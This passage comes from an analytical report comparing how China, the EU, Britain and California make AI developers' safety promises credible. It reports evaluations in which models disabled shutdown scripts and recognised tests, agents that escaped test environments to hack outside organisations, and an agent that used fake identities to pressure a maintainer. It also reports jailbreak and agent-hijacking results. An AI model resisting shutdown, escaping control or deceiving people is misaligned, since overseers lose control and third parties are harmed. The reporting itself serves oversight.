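If Alibaba had met the two-day deadline, the ministry would have known about the flaw by November 26, two weeks before Apache's fix. Officials could have used that time to protect Chinese networks or to break into foreign ones. Because Alibaba missed the deadline, the ministry had almost no head start. The board found no evidence that any country's hackers used the flaw before December 9, apart from some early activity that looked like tests of the engineer's demonstration code.

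Cary and Del Rosso traced where reports go after they reach the ministry. The rules require the ministry to share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to cyberattacks. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Other partners include a military contractor connected to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem, and a university centre that researches both attack and defence.

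This shows that organisations that carry out or support hacking can get the reports, but it doesn't show that they have used a particular one. The two researchers had limited access, because only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can log in to the ministry's platform. Microsoft thought the rule had "likely" contributed to Chinese hackers using more previously unknown flaws, but it had less than a year of data.

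The intelligence service also runs a separate database, to which 151 security companies voluntarily report flaws. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from its membership requirements that these companies must together employ at least 1,190 researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. The companies have agreed to meet these minimums, but nobody outside has counted the actual submissions. At least 48 of the 103 companies that Cary and Del Rosso could identify as members of the industry ministry's new databases also supply the intelligence service.

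Meanwhile, public disclosure fell. Between 2018 and 2020, CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. In 2022, the first full year of the new rule, it published ten. A ban on publishing flaws before a repair exists may explain some of the drop. But if the ministry had been passing reports to manufacturers, the flaws should have appeared once the manufacturers fixed them. At least one foreign manufacturer that obeyed the rule told the researchers it received no reports of flaws that others had found in its products.

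The system could still make Chinese networks safer. Security companies that saw the reports could learn to detect an attack before a patch was available. Cary and Del Rosso consider this benefit likely, but they couldn't confirm that security companies see all the reports. The ministry also helps some app developers fix their products.

Foreign companies have responded by telling Chinese ones less. In July 2025 Microsoft limited the early warnings about flaws in its products that it gives security companies in countries "where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the change followed an investigation into whether a leak had led to a series of hacks. Even an honest Chinese partner would have to pass the warnings on to the government, so Microsoft would have had reason to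 limit them without believing that any partner was dishonest.

### Telling the state and telling the public

Keeping a flaw secret until a repair exists is normal and usually sensible. Attacks on Log4j rose sharply after the flaw became public, before most users had installed the fix. China's rules differ in giving the state early notice of flaws. They also forbid publishing flaws during "major national events" without the police ministry's approval, even if a repair is ready. The phrase has no precise definition, but a party congress would presumably qualify. If so, the rules openly require for software flaws the kind of silence that Piotroski and colleagues inferred from share prices.

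China has since required much faster reporting to the state. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a "relatively major" cybersecurity incident to the authorities within one hour, and other network operators within four, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025). Provincial officials then have an hour to pass the more serious cases to Beijing, but none of these deadlines covers telling the public.

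A report that reaches only the state doesn't help outsiders interpret a company's public silence. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a serious incident has a 20% chance of happening in any quarter. If a company reports 95% of its incidents to the ministry but only 10% to the public, the chance that a publicly silent quarter hides an incident is 18.4%, only slightly below the 20% that outsiders would have assumed anyway.

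Telling the ministry about a problem helps the public if officials then make the company fix it. A promise to report incidents to the Chinese authorities is also fairly credible, because a company that breaks it risks losing official favour as well as paying a fine. But the ministry heard about the Log4j flaw from another body, and only when the flaw was about to become common knowledge. It might never have found out about a flaw that only Alibaba had noticed.

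Employees face similar incentives. The 2021 rules allow officials to fine the person directly in charge if a supplier fails to report a flaw, and to fine those responsible for publishing one too early. An engineer who disagrees with a company's silence therefore has some legal reason to push for a report to the ministry, but takes a personal risk by going to the press. The accounts of the Log4j case describe a penalty for Alibaba Cloud and none for the engineer.

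The public has often learned more from filings and lawsuits under foreign law. Weibo described the state's veto in an American filing, and Alibaba paid $250 million after investors sued in the United States over a private meeting with Chinese regulators. These sources cover only companies that sell shares abroad, which leaves out private AI developers such as DeepSeek. Beijing can also restrict foreign listings, as it showed when it punished Didi for listing in New York.

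## DeepSeek and other Chinese AI developers

DeepSeek doesn't sell shares abroad, so it doesn't file disclosures like the one in which Weibo described the state's veto. But it publishes its model weights, so anyone can download and test its models. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) do the same with many of their models. Foreigners can test these models more freely than most American ones, but they know far less about what the companies do in private or what officials ask of them.

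### What the registration tests cover

Since August 2023, a company has had to register a generative AI service with China's internet regulator before offering it to the public, if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. It must test the model first. A 2024 technical document, which later became a national standard, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions.

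The 31 risks include subversion of state power, discrimination and leaks of trade secrets. The 2024 document also asked companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for these abilities. The registration rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so a developer could use a much stronger model in-house without registering it.

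Registration mainly shows that officials accepted the model's answers on sensitive subjects, and outsiders can't see the scores. By April 2025 the register held 3,739 tools from about 2,353 companies, according to the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The page summarises a paper that MEXC links to DeepSeek and Alibaba. Rejected applicants often got little explanation, so even Chinese developers may not know exactly what officials want.

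Officials have lately paid more attention to severe risks. In July 2026 the authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models, though *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions fairly ordinary concerns such as data leaks and false answers. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, goes further in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the internet regulator's guidance. The framework warns that AI models are starting to improve themselves and that their progress might outrun human control. Its guidelines for developers are advisory, and it carries no penalties of its own.

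### Travel limits, chip guidance and Manus

Besides using party committees and special shares, officials also steer AI companies without publishing rules. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Bloomberg later reported that the authorities had restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, since early 2026. On September 28 it reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chipmaking executives now also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the list of people affected to grow. The separate reports are consistent enough that the limits probably exist, but no published rule shows whom they cover.

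The guidance on chips is also known mostly from unnamed sources. In July 2025 the internet regulator publicly summoned Nvidia, the American chipmaker, over possible hidden tracking or shutdown functions in its H20 chip. The Financial Times reported in September that the regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia's chief executive said he was disappointed, which makes the report more credible. In late January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of the more powerful H200 for several large companies and conditionally allowed DeepSeek to buy it. Officials did not publish the instruction to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D or the conditions on DeepSeek's purchase.

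The case of Manus, which makes an AI agent, is better documented. Its Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion in December 2025. China's commerce ministry announced in January that it would review the deal. Beijing eventually made Meta undo it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA. Moving abroad had not put the company beyond the Chinese government's reach.

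In each case officials wanted to keep talent and technology in China or to reduce reliance on American chips. None of the reports mentions a safety promise. But the travel limits could weaken safety promises, because an engineer who can't easily leave China, and whose children need permission to travel, has more reason to avoid annoying officials. The limits may also keep Chinese safety researchers from meeting foreign colleagues.

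### Promises on severe risks

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drafted by an industry alliance with close government ties. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and study the risks of advanced AI. Seven months earlier in Seoul, Zhipu and other companies had promised to define intolerable risks and to hold back any model that posed them. The December commitments included neither promise.

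In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, proposed a voluntary framework of risk thresholds for companies. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings, and covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control.

That September, DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in a peer-reviewed paper in Nature. Its researchers rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and higher with the filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. They acknowledged that jailbreaks could make the model produce dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that anyone could retrain an open model to remove its protections. But they wrote mostly about harmful or biased answers and did not say how dangerous a model would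 have to be for DeepSeek to withhold it.

### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek set out release conditions on December 3, 2026, in a 12-page policy summary. The fullest account is by Cheng (程, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. In each of four areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control), DeepSeek will place a new model in one of three tiers:

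- L1 is for a model that poses less risk than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may offer it online and publish its weights.
- L2 is for a model that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must check it against red lines, apply stricter safeguards and get explicit approval from its AI ethics committee before publishing the weights.
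- L3 is for a model that matches or exceeds the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it has recorded internally that the remaining risk is safely short of the red lines.

The red-line categories come from version 2.0 of the Shanghai and Concordia framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will approve online service and open weights separately because its online filters aren't released with the weights. It will therefore leave the filters out when it tests every model intended for open release, as Liu (刘, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

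The tiers depend on what competitors have released, so they can loosen without DeepSeek rewriting them. ExploitBench, for example, measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores about 32 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 about 54, while the leading American models score above 75. If DeepSeek judged hacking risk by this benchmark alone, a new model scoring 45 would have been in L2 in early August 2026. After Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of the month, the same model would have dropped to L1 and would no longer have needed the committee's approval.

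DeepSeek could reasonably reply that withholding a single model protects nobody if criminals can already download a stronger one. But if every developer reasons this way, the most permissive one sets the limit for all of them.

The policy might not have constrained DeepSeek's recent releases much. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight models in all five areas it tested, which would probably put the model in L1.

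DeepSeek's ethics committee will have at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It will invite outside experts when necessary. National ethics rules from 2023 also require at least seven members, so DeepSeek may partly be meeting an official requirement. Those rules also call for some outside members, and Liu's account doesn't show whether DeepSeek's committee will have any permanent ones. Liu doubts that companies will strictly enforce promises they write for themselves when safety conflicts with profit.

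DeepSeek promises that every general-purpose release will come with a model card confirming that it assessed the model under the policy, summarising the results and giving its reasons for the release. Outsiders can easily check whether the next card includes these, but they can't check the L3 safety margin, because DeepSeek keeps the record of it.

### How the disclosures compare

Until now, Chinese developers have rarely published safety test results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of the 31 had a result available by launch. The percentage probably makes the companies look worse than they are,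 because many of the 857 models must have been small or specialised and posed little danger. The companies may also have run tests they did not publish.

Zhipu was more careful in releasing GLM-5.3 in August 2026 than those figures suggest. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to finish safety evaluations and strengthen the model's security. Zhipu did the testing with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu admitted that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". The card gives several scores for that ability but none for the safeguards, so readers can't tell what the delay achieved.

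Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu share a column in this comparison, though they don't disclose identical things.

| | Leading US developers | DeepSeek | Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for severe risks | Frameworks with danger thresholds, though several companies have weakened their promises to pause | Policy summary of December 2026 | Zhipu promised a framework at Seoul but missed the deadline; Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign |
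| Safety results for new models | Usually a detailed report at launch | A summary promised in every model card | Seldom published by launch |
| Outside testing | Some by governments and private groups before release | Concordia AI's report, about three months after the model appeared | Zhipu's partners tested GLM-5.3 before the weights came out |
| Incidents | Some public accounts | Coverage of the policy mentions no promise to publish them | Zhipu lists software flaws that its models found |
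| Model weights | Mostly secret | Published | Often published |

Zhipu's list of security flaws is useful, but it concerns other companies' products. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu claimed to have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Given China's 2021 reporting rules, officials may have seen these flaws before the affected companies did, but the public can't tell whether this happened.

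### What open weights let outsiders check

Someone who downloads a model can test it without the developer's permission or knowledge, and the developer can't secretly substitute a better-behaved version. The tester can also remove the safeguards, retrain the model or study its internal workings. State pressure on the developer can't change copies that have already been downloaded abroad.

The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, running the model on chips it owned or rented. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months, partly because it used private tests that could not have been in the model's training data. It chose its tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.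 DeepSeek's figures may all have been accurate, but they came from benchmarks that DeepSeek had selected.

Open weights can also expose a false claim about where a model came from. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared the weights of Huawei's Pangu model with those of Alibaba's Qwen and argued that Huawei had copied Qwen. Huawei denied it, and other researchers questioned the method. Anyone could repeat the comparison because both companies had released their weights.

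DeepSeek's published weights don't reveal what data the company trained on, whether it uses a stronger model internally, how well it protects unreleased models, or what incidents it has had. A test can reveal a dangerous behaviour but can't prove that a model has no hidden ones. Because DeepSeek's filters run on its own servers, testing the downloaded model shows little about how safe the DeepSeek app is.

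Developers also can't withdraw an open-weight model the way Fable was withdrawn. Users downloaded GLM-5.3 more than 410,000 times in one month. Once a developer releases the weights, it permanently loses the ability to control who uses the model or improve its safeguards, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains.

### What outside evaluators found

In September 2025, CAISI published the best-known foreign test of DeepSeek, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and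 stole passwords.

CAISI had a stake in these results. The president's AI plan had required it to evaluate Chinese models, and Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, used the report to declare that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the US government banned its agencies from using DeepSeek's models in October 2026, partly because the company has servers in China. The concern about servers applies more to DeepSeek's own service than to a copy of a model running on an American computer.

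CAISI has also been more open about Chinese models than American ones. It published detailed criticisms of DeepSeek, but left Anthropic to announce CAISI's favourable view of Fable's safeguards. Still, its later work doesn't read like propaganda. In 2025 it found a US model cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best, and in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

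Chinese evaluators have other interests. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's November 2026 report, though Concordia says that the fee was agreed in advance and that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a different DeepSeek model in October. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) called the test an unusual public assessment of a domestic model by a Chinese group.

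| Evaluator and model | Main safety findings |
|---|---|
| Fangcun AI, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | The model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when told to allow it |
| Concordia AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | It rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without filters and 12% with them; jailbreaks that adapted to its defences cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 |

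The two shutdown figures come from different models and tests, so their similarity doesn't confirm either one. Concordia also warns that V4 Pro often recognised a standard shutdown test as a test, so it might behave differently in real use. The jailbreak findings are firmer because CAISI, which had reasons to look for faults, and Concordia, which was working for DeepSeek, both found that determined users could get past the safeguards.

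The results for other developers were also mixed. CAISI (2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, but the evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the test didn't compare how well the safeguards worked.

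The joint test gave Moonshot a few days' warning of what its model could do. Moonshot published the weights anyway, as TechInformed reports. The release broke no known promise, because Moonshot had not committed to a threshold for hacking ability.

### Staff who object

No employee of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu is publicly known to have resigned or signed an open letter over severe AI risks. This could mean that staff are content, that they raise concerns privately, or that they think speaking out is too dangerous, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

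Staff at these companies sometimes voice worries about AI in general. At a state-run internet conference in November 2025, the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli said he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society and warned that it could eventually take most jobs. He was speaking for the company, so this was hardly dissent, but it shows that officials don't forbid the subject.

Criticism of an employer is more likely to be anonymous. During the Pangu dispute, someone claiming to work in Huawei's AI laboratory posted a long account online accusing colleagues of passing off other companies' models as their own. In 2019, Chinese programmers used GitHub, an American code-sharing site, to protest against working 12 hours a day, six days a week, and several Chinese browsers then blocked the page. The critics in both cases chose a foreign website, where Chinese companies couldn't delete their posts,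 but outsiders couldn't easily verify who they were. The 2026 travel limits will presumably make staff at leading AI companies even more cautious about signing their names.

### Whether state control makes the promises stronger

Beijing could probably enforce safety rules faster than Washington. It undid a $2 billion acquisition by a foreign company and influenced orders for advanced chips without publishing a rule. If officials decided that every L3 model had to stay closed, they could within days tell the few companies capable of building one. Chinese courts would be unlikely to delay them the way an American court delayed the Pentagon's action against Anthropic.

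Chinese officials may soon have more formal powers. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which registration mostly leaves out. But this was only a plan, with no published thresholds or penalties. Officials also want Chinese companies to catch up with American ones, and they could tell a company to go ahead with a release as quickly as they could stop an unsafe one.

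Foreigners would also struggle to tell whether companies were obeying. They have learned about earlier interventions, and at least one possible investigation, from unnamed sources. According to InternetUA, Gizmodo reported in September that the internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. If the regulator clears the companies or punishes them quietly, outsiders may never hear the result.

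Both views can be right, since Chinese officials may be able to make a company keep its promise even if nobody abroad can confirm that it did. The new law would help outsiders most if it required companies to publish their test results and officials to publish penalties. Foreign researchers could then run the same tests on open models and compare the scores. But if the law led companies to keep their strongest models closed, as DeepSeek's policy might already do, outsiders could test those models only through a service the company controls, if it offered one.

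## Published legal duties and government testing in the European Union, Britain and California

The European Union and California have made some safety promises compulsory through published rules. Britain has no comparable law, so its AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. A published duty should be more credible than a private understanding, because outsiders know what the company must do and officials can't quietly waive that duty. But so far, most of the new evidence under the European and Californian rules has gone to officials, and the British institute has told the public more.

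### What the EU asks of frontier developers

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires any company offering a general-purpose model there to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

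A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, fills in the details. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks. Signatories write a safety framework with tiers of risk and record how and why they change it. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model around the time it goes on sale, and must justify any lack of testing by an independent evaluator. They also report serious incidents within a set time of learning that their model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

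One clause requires the framework to describe whether, and by what process, governments and other outsiders influence decisions to develop, release or use a model. A developer that regularly let the US Commerce Department approve its customers would have to describe that arrangement. The clause probably wouldn't cover a single phone call from an official, because one call isn't a process.

Another clause requires a company to give the AI Office its model reports unredacted, unless national security laws that apply to the company require redactions. That exception includes American law, so a company could withhold a classified test result. But an American official's informal request is not a law, and a company that redacted a report only because the official asked would break the code.

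The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require them to publish incident reports.

### Who signed, and what they gained

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. TechInformed reports that xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the code as "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of it, calling it too restrictive. No Chinese developer is on the list.

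Meta still has to obey the Act, and signing mostly changes how a company proves that it does. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, other companies must show compliance in another way, such as by comparing their own measures with the code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported a general expectation that signatories would also face smaller fines.

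The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that this was an exaggeration, but the Commission did make refusing inconvenient, which is a mild form of informal pressure. Unlike the Pentagon in its talks with Anthropic, the Commission published the consequences of refusing beforehand and applied them to everyone. Signing binds a company very little, because a signatory may withdraw at any time. The Act is the main constraint, since a company can escape it only by leaving the European market.

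### The Commission's questions about escaped agents

Before August 2026, the AI Office could only request access to models. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. The Commission can now demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires each demand for access to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusing. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. By contrast, Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable in June and received nothing in writing until that evening.

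Two incidents that summer first tested these powers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Foo reported on July 31, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was talking to both companies. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes an official saying that both had told the Commission privately before the incidents became public. If so, the companies were already reporting to the Commission two days before it could fine them.

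The AI Office generally tries such conversations first and keeps its formal powers for when they fail. In this case the companies volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the first requests covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests in two speeches without naming the companies.

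On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that it "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work, and that treating an escaped test agent as a product in service was "a bit of a stretch". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI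 Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both arguments from Euronews.

Scannell's argument is stronger for a model that nobody in Europe could yet buy, because the exemption doesn't protect a model already on sale. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran partly on GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, that hurts his argument, since OpenAI had put GPT-5.6 on general release on July 9. The exemption also excludes testing in "real world conditions", although OpenAI presumably never meant to test its agents on Hugging Face. Both incidents happened before the Commission's powers began, which may give the companies another defence.

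OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, agreeing to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. The code is voluntary and can't extend the Act, so breaking that commitment may not be grounds for a fine. Outsiders can still fairly ask whether the companies kept their word, whatever a court decides about the exemption.

The companies had announced both breaches themselves. The public has also learned which subjects the AI Office asked about and that it found the volunteered documents inadequate. That finding is useful because readers of the companies' own accounts couldn't have known what was missing. But the replies remain confidential. The Commission's scientific advisers warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, though they gave no public count.

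### Pressure on the Commission

The Commission faces pressure from the US government too. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, feared that Washington would treat AI enforcement as another attack on American business (quoted in Bertuzzi 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*). The US government could also make the Commission's work harder by restricting which models companies may share with foreign governments.

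Companies also have leverage over European officials. The industry has repeatedly argued that the Act diverts money from engineers to lawyers, and developers can launch new models later in Europe than elsewhere. Sometimes a late launch only means that a company is finishing its compliance work, but officials still have to worry about voters who can't get the newest products.

The AI Office has few staff to help it resist this. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.

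The tariff threat did not stop the Commission from questioning two American companies in October. Fining one would be a harder test, and outsiders may struggle to interpret the result. If the investigations are delayed until January, officials might be preparing a stronger case, or they might be worried about tariffs. But the public will know that the investigations were planned, so officials will find it harder to drop them without an explanation.

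### Britain's access by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's technology department and has no regulation to enforce. Developers give it access by agreement, in some respects more than customers get. AISI describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off a model's filters to find out what the model can do. A developer that disliked its findings could withdraw access without breaking any law.

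On July 28, 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all related tests and found no evidence of real-world harm.

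The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI found 19 attempted attacks by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. AISI named both companies when it published its account in early August, barely a week after the discovery, and began searching about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour. It also urged caution because its test design had encouraged the attacks. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

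AISI's follow-up report in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, was more critical. Researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, but it attacked just as often. Asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. The model therefore had not simply mistaken the maintainer for part of an exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may not have improved as much as the lower rate suggests. Anthropic's assessment, published the same month, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

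### When a dependent tester publishes bad news

AISI had good reasons to publish in August even if it cared about keeping Anthropic's goodwill. The malicious proposal was on a public website, and the maintainer could have exposed it. AISI was partly at fault because its network controls had let the agent out, so hiding the incident would have looked like protecting itself. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, which made another escaped agent less embarrassing for any one company. Ordinary customers also could not buy the tested configuration.

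The October report is better evidence of AISI's independence. AISI had already disclosed the incident and could have stopped there, but it ran further experiments and published results that ruled out the most reassuring explanation for the model's behaviour. Outsiders learned how Mythos 5 acted when told that its target was real. Anthropic had not disclosed this, and may not have known it, because the incident happened on AISI's systems.

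Neither report shows what AISI would do with a finding that only it and the developer knew about, such as a serious flaw in a product's safeguards a week before launch. The developer would have far more to lose, and there would be no maintainer ready to make the finding public. AISI would also have a legitimate reason to stay silent, since details could help attackers until the developer fixed the flaw. Its silence about a new model is therefore only weak evidence that the model did well in testing. Britain could strengthen that evidence by giving AISI a legal right to test, or developers could promise in advance to let it publish a summary whatever the result.

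### What California requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish a justification within 30 days. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for OpenAI or Anthropic. The law thus makes it illegal for a company to break its published safety promises, but the company still writes those promises and can weaken them if it publishes a reason.

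The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk. That flexibility matters more as developers learn to build strong models with less computing power.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Developers normally have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could probably argue that the Hugging Face break-in fell into none of these categories. Under the EU code, by contrast,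 developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

These incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, so outsiders may learn how many incidents there were but not which company had them. For now, SB 53 mainly guarantees that outsiders can read a developer's framework and compare it with earlier versions. In July 2025 legislators added a duty to hire a third-party evaluator, but they removed it before passing the bill, so a developer only has to disclose whether it used one.

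### California's suit and the federal challenge

On November 16 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That allegation goes beyond SB 53's main duty, which is for a company to follow its own framework, because a company can do that and still have inadequate safeguards. The state has yet to prove its claims, and OpenAI may settle. If the case continues, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question staff under oath, and some of that evidence could become public. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became much easier to understand after it went to court.

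Meanwhile the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. That December Trump ordered a task force to be set up to challenge such laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override them. An executive order can't repeal SB 53, but a state that depends on federal money might hesitate to pass a stricter law.

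SB 53 might survive such pressure fairly well, since CSIS finds that the state laws that passed largely mirror existing industry practice. Illinois has more to lose because its recently approved law requires third-party evaluation. A federal law that overrode that requirement without replacing it would remove a source of evidence that developers don't control.

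## Inspecting Huawei and TikTok for control by a foreign state

An outside evaluator can test what a company has built, but the company may still have to obey its own government later. Britain faced this problem with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and the United States faced it with TikTok, the video app that belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. Officials wanted to know what each product already did, what a software update could make it do, and whether its maker could refuse an order from Beijing.

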